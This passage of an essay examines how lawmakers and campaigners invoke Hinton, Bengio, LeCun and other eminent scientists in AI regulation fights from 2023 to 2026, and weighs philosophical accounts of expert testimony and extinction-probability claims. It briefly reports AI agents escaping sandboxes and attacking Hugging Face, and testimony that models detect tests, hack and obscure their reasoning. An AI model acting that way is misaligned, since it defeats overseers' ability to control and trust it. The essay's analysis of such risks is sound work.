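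Bengio suggested criminal penalties for using AI to counterfeit a person's voice, image or name, at least as severe as those for counterfeiting money. When the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, asked what Congress should do soon, all three witnesses broadly agreed on a federal agency for AI, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That September Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan for an independent body that would license advanced AI. The plan resembled what the witnesses had supported, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had already recommended a licensing agency to the same subcommittee in May, and Congress never passed the plan. In 2025 Congress did make one kind of AI forgery a crime, as part of a ban on publishing intimate images of people without their consent. The law's sponsors credited teenage victims who had campaigned for it.

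LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023. He argued that companies should release their models openly so that many people could examine and improve them. The federal government has been more receptive to this idea than to Bengio's. The Biden administration decided in July 2024 not to restrict open models for the moment, and the Trump administration encouraged them in its AI plan a year later. But Meta and many smaller companies had lobbied for the same policy, so LeCun's testimony was probably a small part of the reason.

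That autumn Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, also held nine closed forums with invited experts. Max Tegmark attended the second and complained that lawmakers were moving too slowly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. Bengio and Russell attended the December forum on extreme risks, as did Andrew Ng, who thinks such risks are overblown. Mike Capps, a technology executive who attended the seventh forum, told Fortune (2023) that the senators were well informed and that he saw disagreement among the panelists but not among the senators.

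Hearing both sides is good practice, but it means senators can always find an eminent scientist who agrees with them. The forums' May 2024 plan called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left most questions about extreme risk to Senate committees.

### The European Commission president's speech

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She attributed it to hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts without naming any of them.

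She quoted the scientists to support a decision already made, since the Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement existed. In the speech she also proposed something the statement had not asked for, an international panel on AI like the one that reviews climate science for governments.

Bengio had more influence on European rules later, through much less visible work. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the EU asked outside experts to write a code of practice explaining how. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce those risks. The code, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the risks companies must assess.

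This is probably the clearest case of a government adopting something that one of the laureates worked on, but it is an imperfect example of deference because hundreds of people commented on the drafts and signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, but Meta, where LeCun still worked, refused.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, to publish a safety plan, and to be able to shut a model down completely. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

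Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. LeCun said that regulating basic research and development would have "apocalyptic consequences" for the AI ecosystem. Ng objected to regulating a technology instead of its uses, giving the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt universities and open-source developers, who depend on models that companies release.

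Politicians on each side cited the scientists who agreed with them. Wiener quoted Hinton and Bengio in his press releases. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Li as California's leading academic in AI. Wiener had published an outline of his bill in September 2023, before Hinton or Bengio endorsed it, and Pelosi represented a city whose technology companies mostly opposed the bill. Both probably cited famous scientists to support positions they would have taken anyway.

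Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

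These reasons don't closely match any scientist's. LeCun opposed the bill because he thinks fears of catastrophe are baseless, whereas Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Li was mostly worried about researchers, while Newsom was mostly worried about which models the bill covered. If he deferred to either of them, his stated reasons don't show it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also lobbied against the bill, and their lobbying may have influenced him more than any of the scientists did.

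On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead a group advising the state on AI. His press release called her the "godmother of AI". The title gave the public the impression that somebody important was now in charge of the problem, but it had no bearing on the quality of her objections to SB 1047. The press release did not emphasize that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

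The group did have an effect, however. In June 2025 it recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents. That September Newsom signed SB 53, a law by Wiener that requires the largest developers to do both, and said it built on the group's report. California appears to have adopted the group's proposal, but eminent and less eminent people had written that proposal together, and companies found it much easier to accept than SB 1047.

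### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at its AI safety summit in November 2023 and asked Bengio to chair it. The report was meant to give governments a shared summary of what researchers know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full report.

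Bengio and a team of writers draft the text from published research, with administrative support from Britain's AI Security Institute. About 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD can each nominate a member of an advisory panel. The panel, senior advisers, and outside reviewers from companies and civil society comment on the drafts. Bengio and the writers consider the comments but decide what goes in, so governments can't veto a sentence, whereas they can in the summaries of the UN's climate panel.

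The report makes no policy recommendations. The 2025 edition says that experts disagree widely about loss of control, with some considering it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Hinton and many of his critics could agree with that summary. Bengio left out his own views, which are much stronger.

A panel's authority differs from one person's mainly because other people have had a chance to object to the panel's claims. When Hinton gives an interviewer a probability of extinction, nobody checks it before it appears. In the Safety Report, a claim about how models behave has a citation that readers can follow, and it stayed in after people with other views commented on it. The senior advisers to the 2025 edition included Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks AI should be treated as a normal technology.

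The process has weaknesses too. Bengio chose many of the writers, and the experts' opinions are only partly independent. A text that has to satisfy so many people may also play down a danger that only a few of them understand. Still, a minister who knows nothing about AI has more reason to trust the report than to trust either Bengio or LeCun alone.

Governments that commission a report don't have to act on it. Two weeks after the first edition appeared, Vice President JD Vance told another government AI summit, in Paris, that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States then declined to back the 2026 edition, *Time* reported. Some governments have quoted the panel of scientists they invited, but it is hard to name a law that resulted from its work.

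### The Senate briefing of September 2026

*Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Bernie Sanders had invited senators of both parties to a private briefing the following week. The speakers were to be Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

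Sanders had already made up his mind about AI risk. He had proposed legislation to pause AI development by August. *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* (Combs, 2025) reports that he had also appeared with Hinton at Georgetown University in November 2025 to warn about unemployment and the lack of regulation. His letter to senators cited Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic as the reason for the briefing, and promised them "some of the leading experts in the world". The invitation therefore gave Hinton a hearing and Sanders a famous supporter.

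The hour-long briefing on 16 September was closed to the public. Afterwards Hinton warned reporters that Congress had maybe a year left to regulate AI. 虎嗅网 reported that he said on a podcast in October that the meeting had made him slightly more optimistic, but that the senators who came were already more worried about AI than most of Congress. A briefing can give such senators better arguments, but few of them need to be persuaded to worry.

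Ma reported that Hinton told *The Atlantic* that one argument resonated with the senators, a comparison of AI regulation to the way the Food and Drug Administration makes sure that medicines are safe. By early October, headlines presented this as Hinton's own proposal, including the headline of Shibu's (2026) *He Helped Create Modern AI*. But the Chinese account of the podcast describes it as an idea that came up at the briefing and that Hinton agreed with.

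Senators had already heard the idea from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who recommended an FDA-style safety review to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required developers to submit their most advanced models to government testing before release. If Congress eventually passes something similar, Hinton will have helped to popularise the idea, but the senators most likely to vote for it already had it before he promoted it.

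### The shutdown bill and the superintelligence ban

In the week of the briefing, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if nobody objects. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the bill by objecting. According to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026), Paul said Congress needed more facts and asked whether every search engine would need a shutdown switch.

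According to the newspaper, the bill would give the government the power to shut systems down. Everett and Gold (2026), who had interviewed Kennedy, wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that companies would control the switch. Their account is probably right.

Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity has come up on the Senate floor, The News International reported. But he told CNN that week that a kill switch wouldn't work in the long run. If senators had been deferring to him, they would not have started with this bill. Kennedy chose it for a practical reason, telling Everett and Gold that a fuller AI bill "would be impossible" before the November midterms. His warning on the Senate floor that a model could become "the Terminator" drew more on film than on Hinton.

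Other senators were negotiating a bill that would give developers a "duty of care" to avoid catastrophic risks and let federal authorities ask a court to block dangerous models. Hinton wants the company to prove that its model is safe, as a drug company must, but under this bill the government would have to show that a model is dangerous. This difference is important because the company knows far more about the model than the government does.

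On 23 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed a much stricter law. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026).

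Sanders's bill appeared a week after Hinton spoke to senators, but Sanders had been working towards something like it for months. He shares Hinton's view of the danger but proposes a stronger response. In October 2025 Hinton signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The bill's ban is permanent, with no such condition. In the October 2026 podcast, Hinton called the choice between racing ahead and stopping unrealistic.

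### An insider without a famous prize

Two weeks after the briefing, Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a different Senate subcommittee, which Hawley chaired. Kokotajlo, who has no Turing Award or Nobel Prize, used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI and now leads a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he introduced himself by his former job at OpenAI and said he had resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

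His main concern was that companies are trying to automate AI research. He guessed there was about a 50% chance they would succeed by the end of 2028. People at an AI company would then be like a board of directors whose entire staff is AI, relying on explanations written by AI to know what was going on. He thought misbehaviour would also become harder to notice, because models are getting better at detecting tests and at hacking, and their written reasoning is becoming less informative.

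Kokotajlo proposed that companies be much more open about incidents, and complained that OpenAI had let the evaluation group METR investigate only one of several, with six days on site. He also proposed that companies use less of their computing power for AI research. He said recent estimates suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs this way, and that cutting the share to 10% would slow the race and free up computing power for customers and safety research.

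Kokotajlo's account was more concrete than anything Hinton is known to have told the senators, and they can check parts of it, for example by asking OpenAI how long METR's investigators were allowed to stay. The 50% forecast is a guess, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. He left OpenAI in 2024, so his inside knowledge is more than two years old, and he quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher still there, for a view of current work.

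His invitation shows that a witness doesn't need a famous prize to be heard. In 2025 Vice President Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others about a race to superintelligence. Vance's policies didn't noticeably change, so politicians can ignore a forecaster without a famous prize as easily as they can ignore a laureate.

### The Trump administration's resistance

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026, after Coxon's warning, he still strongly opposed the calls for regulation, while members of his own party were writing bills.

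The Trump administration's position on regulation is close to LeCun's, but there is little sign that it came from him. Officials usually justify it by citing economic growth and competition with China, an argument LeCun rarely makes. He has also publicly criticised the administration for cutting research funding.

Hinton has made it harder for Republicans to follow him. In an October 2026 interview, he called Trump a "corrupt, senile felon" and criticised his understanding of AI (Common Dreams, *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*, 2026). A Republican senator who wants to regulate AI now has a reason to cite somebody else. The interview also makes it easy for opponents to treat Hinton's warnings about AI as part of his dislike of the president, although he began making them while Biden was in office.

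### Other reasons for politicians to worry

McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that politicians had become more willing to regulate AI by September 2026, though he expected no quick results. Hinton's opinion can't easily explain this shift, because it had hardly changed. He gave his 10% to 20% estimate in December 2024, two months after the Nobel announcement made him more famous. When Altman testified to senators the following May, the blogger thezvi complained in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that almost everyone in the room treated AI as a normal technology. Much of the discussion was about whether to stop states from regulating it.

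Incidents are a better explanation than deference to famous scientists. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the investigators published their findings in August, and Coxon resigned in September. A safety bill from senators of both parties was already gaining support by 10 September, six days before Hinton spoke (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

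Politicians and campaigners also often cited insiders. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) introduced an interview with the Democratic senator by noting that warnings were increasingly coming from inside the industry. In *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026), former congressman Brad Carson urged Congress to listen to the people building AI. Unlike a professor, a company that says its own product may be dangerous is speaking against its apparent interest.

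Hinton may still have influenced how senators understood the incidents. Someone who had heard him talk about subgoals for three years was more likely to see the Hugging Face attack as an early loss of control, while someone who had never heard of existential risk might have agreed with LeCun that it was a case of bad computer security. This influence is real but hard to measure, and Hinton shares it with Bengio, Russell, many less famous researchers, and a number of films.

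Senators who support regulation may also be following public opinion. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Gallup did not ask about extinction, and voters who want rules may be thinking of jobs, children or privacy. Public support for rules predated the burst of bills in September 2026 by more than a year, so it probably made regulation easier for senators to back without determining when they acted.

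Lobbyists are pushing for both lighter and stricter AI regulation. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation, and Carson helped to set up a rival. Hinton said in the October podcast that large AI companies usually support "reasonable" regulation until somebody writes down a specific rule. He made an exception for Amodei's proposal that companies slow the development of the most advanced models together, giving it an A and Amodei an A+ for the courage to suggest it. Politicians who later adopt the proposal could cite either the laureate or the executive.

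Party interest only partly explains politicians' concern about AI risk. A ban on superintelligence suits Sanders, who has long wanted to curb the power of technology billionaires, but Hawley and Kennedy are Republicans whose president opposes regulation, and it would have been easier for them to say nothing. Their concern is hard to attribute to Hinton in particular, but it is some evidence that politicians can take the risk seriously even when their party gives them no reason to.

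Congress had passed none of these bills by the September briefing. Senator Kennedy told Everett and Gold that a fuller bill was also unlikely in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January 2027. Hinton and Bengio will presumably get more invitations, but any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

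## When does a famous name take the place of an argument?

Citing a famous scientist is often reasonable, because nobody can check everything personally. It becomes a problem when people use the name to settle a question that still needs an argument. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give an expert's word, and their disagreement helps us judge how both sides of the AI dispute use the three laureates.

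### Should an expert's word replace your own reasons?

Linda Zagzebski argued in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* that people who recognise an authority on some subject should believe what the authority believes and set aside their own reasons. She compares this to stopping at a red light. Drivers who accept the law's authority may still have reasons to keep going, such as being in a hurry, but they don't weigh them against the light. Zagzebski thinks people are justified in deferring to an authority if they have honestly concluded that they are more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out for themselves.

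Her main argument is that someone who keeps second-guessing a better judge loses accuracy, much as people do when they try to predict a random sequence. Suppose a lamp flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, at random, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always pick green, so they are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern and pick green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

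Jennifer Lackey rejects this view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. She argues that an expert is an advisor whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else, as jurors weigh expert witnesses from both sides. She points out that people could do as well as the rats by treating the expert's word as very strong evidence, without setting their own reasons aside. They would do even better by following the expert except when they know the expert is wrong.

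Lackey also asks what Zagzebski's followers should do when two authorities contradict each other. If Hinton's word and LeCun's word each replace a listener's own reasons, the listener has no reasons left for choosing between them. Followers who later drop an authority also lack reasons of their own, because they never collected any. Someone who took Hinton's word in 2015 would have believed that AI was at least 55 years away, and would have had to reverse that belief in 2023 without knowing why.

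Lackey says laypeople can often tell who explains a subject clearly and listens to their concerns, even when they can't tell who is right. The advisor model has a weakness too, because a good explainer can be wrong, and Hinton and LeCun both explain things well. Zagzebski's account seems right for a pharmacist's warning, where experts agree and a customer's own guess would only add errors. Lackey's is the better guide on extinction, because experts disagree about it and she expects experts to give reasons.

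Lackey illustrates this with an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist hasn't seen the scans and is only repeating what a competent colleague told her just before the appointment. The diagnosis is correct, and the oncologist may even know that it is. Lackey still thinks the oncologist shouldn't assert it as an expert, since she couldn't answer the patient's questions about it.

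Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday arguments, gave listeners a more practical test. In *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997) he treated such appeals as reasonable but always open to challenge, and proposed six questions, which come to roughly this:

- How credible is this person as an expert?
- Is the person an expert in the field the claim belongs to?
- What exactly did the person say, and does the claim follow from it?
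- Is the person trustworthy?
- Do other experts agree?
- What evidence is the opinion based on?

On Walton's view, an appeal to an expert goes wrong when somebody uses the expert's standing to stop listeners from asking these questions.

### Statements with signatures and no reasons

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no account of how AI could cause extinction, how likely that is or what anybody should do about it.

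The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the signatories first, starting with Hinton and Bengio, followed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also listed Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and mentioned that Meta's leaders had not signed.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, meaning that everybody would know it and know that everybody else knew it. If fifty researchers each worry about AI in private and think the other 49 would laugh, a list of their signatures shows them that they can speak, even though it teaches them nothing new about AI.

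A list of names is the right kind of evidence that experts are worried, and it counts against the claim that no serious researcher fears extinction. But the press release also described the signatories as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems. The list can't establish that, because it leaves Walton's question about evidence unanswered.

Some signatories worked in fields other than AI. Laurence Tribe is a constitutional lawyer. Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies the effects of nuclear war, could speak with authority about one of the dangers in the comparison, but not about AI. Both may have studied the arguments carefully. If they signed mainly because Hinton had, they were in the position of Lackey's oncologist. A reader cannot tell from the list why they signed.

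Surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities suggest what the CAIS statement lost by giving no reasons. In the first, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* then reports the reasons given by a new sample. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems were more important, 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet. One person couldn't see why somebody would not just shut off the computer. Russell's coffee robot example addresses that question, but nothing in the statement would have led this person to it.

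Some people also took the comparison with nuclear war to mean that AI is equally dangerous, and disagreed with the sentence for that reason. Others could have read it as saying only that AI belongs on the same list. This ambiguity probably made the sentence easier to sign, but it also obscures what the signatories agreed on.

The second statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* again gives common knowledge as the purpose, this time of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build superintelligence. A short preface lists the feared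 harms, from job losses to extinction, without arguing that any of them will happen.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the call for a prohibition, as did Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute's release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), advertised five Nobel laureates: Hinton, two other physics laureates, an economist, and Beatrice Fihn, who led a campaign that won the Peace Prize. Of the five, only Hinton has helped build the technology.

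The value of a celebrity's signature depends on what it is meant to support. Whether a country should take a risk is partly a question of values, and Prince Harry's opinion on that counts as much as anyone's. The range of signers is also good evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines. But whether people could control such a machine is a technical question, and the signatures of actors and royals are not evidence about it.

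The organisers did not always keep the two separate. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence "and experts want to ban it". The 95% figure seems to come from a poll in which 5% supported the present lack of regulation, but people who chose another answer don't necessarily oppose a race. Some experts do want a ban, but LeCun does not. The Center for AI Safety told its newsletter readers that the signatories included the two most cited scientists of all time, Hinton and Bengio, whom it had called the most cited computer scientists in 2023. They earned nearly all of those citations for deep learning, so the grander title adds no evidence about superintelligence.

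Critics and defenders argued about whether such a vague demand is useful. thezvi recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, considered the statement counterproductive. Ball said any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it could take a global body with enormous power. He also didn't see how existing research could continue in practice if nobody could build superintelligence until it was proven safe. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out a plan. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

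Alexander and Tegmark are right that people can make a moral demand before working out the details. But people who opposed child labour could see the children in the factories, whereas the harm from superintelligence is a prediction. Someone who doubts the prediction needs an argument for it, and the only support for it in the statement is the names of people who believe it.

### Probabilities without a derivation

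Hinton's estimates of the danger have varied in size, and also in what they are estimates of:

| When | What Hinton said |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Between 0% and 100% that AI wipes out humanity; "not inconceivable" |
| 2024 | More than 50% for the existential threat in his own view; 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's opinions |
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years |
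| 2025 | 10% to 20% that AI takes over |
| September 2026 | 10% for extinction within ten years is not "unreasonable" |
| October 2026 | 10% to 20% for extinction in the coming decades |

An AI takeover is different from human extinction, and the time periods don't match well either. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean 27% over 30 years (1 − 0.9³), above Hinton's usual range. He may think that most of the danger comes early, but he and others now use "10% to 20%" as a slogan for whichever disaster is under discussion.

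In 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but didn't say so because other people put it lower, and that 10% to 20% was a plausible figure once he took account of the views of everyone he knew. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign around Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes only the part about 50%. Most news reports give only the lower figure, as though it were his own. Neither version passes Walton's test, which is to check exactly what the expert said.

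Hinton's lower figure, 15%, blends several people's opinions. If his own estimate is 55% and his colleagues average 5%, he gets 15% by giving his own estimate a fifth of the weight (0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 5 = 15). Readers who try to be fair to both sides by averaging his 15% with a sceptic's 0% may be counting the sceptics twice.

Hinton doesn't claim to have calculated his estimate of the risk. In 2025 he called it "just a wild guess", TechSpot reported. In September 2026 he told ABC Radio in Australia that experts were going by instinct, according to Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*. He said the honest range was well above 1% and well below 99%.

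Experts still have good reason to give numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to lead the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. When Hinton told Channel 4 in November 2026 that there was "a significant chance" of extermination, his viewers probably agreed no more closely on what he meant. With numbers, people can at least see whether they disagree, and a government can compare the risk with others it already regulates.

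The usual objection is that a famous scientist's number sounds like a measurement. Jensen Huang raised it in a September 2026 interview, reported in *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), where he called such predictions "hurtful". According to DoNews' Chinese report *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang"), Huang also said that Hinton's figure rested on neither science nor research, and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific.

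Huang is right about that, but he had given his own number. That same week Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quoted him as saying there is "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. Zero is harder to defend than 10% because it requires ruling out every route to disaster. Huang also has a financial interest in the question, since his company sells most of the chips that AI runs on.

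According to DoNews, Hinton replied in *The Guardian* that he wasn't predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said that nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of overturning. The comparison makes his AI estimate seem somewhat better supported than it is, since a figure for a car would come from crash records. But nobody would get into the car at 2% either, so Hinton could make the same point with the range he gave ABC Radio instead of a figure that looks more exact than it is.

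The public also understands these numbers differently from the people who give them. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be laboratory shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

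A probability becomes more useful when it comes with its parts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the danger into six steps and estimated each one on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

1. By 2070 people are able to build AI that plans and acts capably in the world (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build it (80%).
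3. Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will (40%).
4. Some of these systems seek power in damaging ways (65%).
5. They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these estimates come to about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. Every input was a judgment, but a reader can see where to disagree. Somebody who shares LeCun's confidence in engineers might put the third step at 5%, which lowers the total to about 0.6%. Hinton's figure can't be broken into steps like this, so a listener can only accept or reject it.

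### Counting laureates

Writers arguing that the danger is real often begin with the Turing Award. Fortune (2023) reported that "two of the three tech pioneers" known as the godfathers of AI saw it as a potential source of humanity's downfall. A video script by jai, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with the prize and its three winners, then quotes Hinton and Bengio against LeCun.

The script is a fair reply to LeCun. He had called people who warned of severe risk "professional scaremongers", and said it was a "simple fact" that the people terrified of human-level AI are rarely the ones who build AI models. That is a claim about who believes what, and jai answers it by naming people who build AI and are worried. But the script gives almost no reason to think they are right, and it ends by quoting another famous figure, Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually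 take control.

Alarm among two out of three experts is very weak evidence about the danger itself. If only 30% of deep-learning experts were alarmed, a random group of three would still include at least two alarmed experts 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³).

Hinton himself used a version of this argument in autumn 2023, in an exchange quoted in Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*. He wrote that because LeCun thought the risk of a takeover was tiny, LeCun must put a big weight on his own opinion and very little on those of "many other equally qualified experts". LeCun replied that "the assumptions you and those equally qualified experts are making are wrong".

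Hinton's arithmetic is right. If LeCun put the risk at zero and ten equally qualified colleagues put it at 10% on average, he would move to about 9% by giving each of them as much weight as himself. To stay below 0.1%, he would have to give all ten together less than 1% of the weight. Philosophers call people who are equally likely to be mistaken about a question epistemic peers. On the view Lackey describes, it is irrational to hold on to a belief that a peer rejects unless there is some reason to think that the peer is the one who is wrong.

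LeCun replies that Hinton's assumptions are wrong. This is a legitimate reply, since one of two people with equal general qualifications can still rely on a bad assumption about a particular question. But it is incomplete, because LeCun's post did not say which assumptions were wrong or why. Hinton could have said the same about LeCun's assumptions, and neither man would have learned anything.

The exchange could easily have gone further. *Munk AI debate*, a response to the Toronto debate by a critic of LeCun, traces most of the disagreement to LeCun's belief that he knows in broad outline how to make a human-level AI subservient. The critic argues on technical grounds that LeCun's design would produce machines that pursue their own interests. Other people can examine that claim without considering either side's prizes.

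Hinton's own career is an awkward example for his argument. In the 1970s nearly all of his equally qualified colleagues thought neural networks were a dead end, and he gave his own opinion a lot of weight. One can defend him by separating what a scientist works on from what he believes. A researcher can spend years on an idea that he admits will probably fail, since the field gains if somebody tries it. Telling the public that a danger is negligible is different, because other people may be harmed if that is wrong.

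### Explaining opponents away

In his October 2026 interview, LeCun both made an argument and attacked his opponents' state of mind. He argued that OpenAI's agents escaped because their sandboxes were badly made, a claim investigators can check. He also called Dario Amodei "deluded" and later "crazy". Forlini reports that LeCun said effective altruists in AI laboratories suffer from "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions, and that "apparently people are having mental issues".

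Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at several laboratories and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. People who believe they may be helping to kill everybody would be distressed whether or not the belief is true, so their distress shows that they are sincere but gives no reason to think they are wrong.

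LeCun also mentioned that Amodei's sister is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. The marriage is a possible source of bias, but it doesn't affect whether a sandbox was secure.

Yann LeCun's account of his opponents' motives has changed. In 2023 Andrew Ng said that big technology companies were lying about AI's risks to bring in rules that would shut out competitors. LeCun said then that he hadn't used the word "lying". According to VentureBeat, he thought some technology leaders were "genuinely worried", and that an "unwarranted superiority complex" led them to trust themselves with AI but not the public. By November 2026 he was writing that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers" so that governments would make open models illegal and Amodei would stay in control (Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist'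 in Open-Weights Feud*). Anthropic denies having sought such a ban.

Within two months, LeCun has said both that Amodei is deluded and that he hypes dangers to keep control. Both explanations could be true, since a person can sincerely hold a belief that benefits him, but only the first implies that Amodei believes his own warnings. Offering both suggests that LeCun is more certain that Amodei is wrong than he is about the reason.

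In his November post, LeCun was replying to a video in which Amodei told Congress that once a company releases a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use the model or take it back. That is true whatever Amodei's motives are. LeCun has often argued that the benefits of open models outweigh this drawback, but here he instead compared Amodei to the Ottoman rulers who banned printing in Arabic.

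The other side does this too. According to DoNews, Hinton said in his October *Guardian* interview that the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, along with Elon Musk, see themselves as supermen who ought to run society. That may fairly describe some of them, but it doesn't answer Andreessen's case against regulation. jai wrote that LeCun was misrepresenting the field "whether he realizes it or not", and one online critic decided that he was trolling and had no thought-out position on the risk, though LeCun's lectures and his exchange with Russell show that he does.

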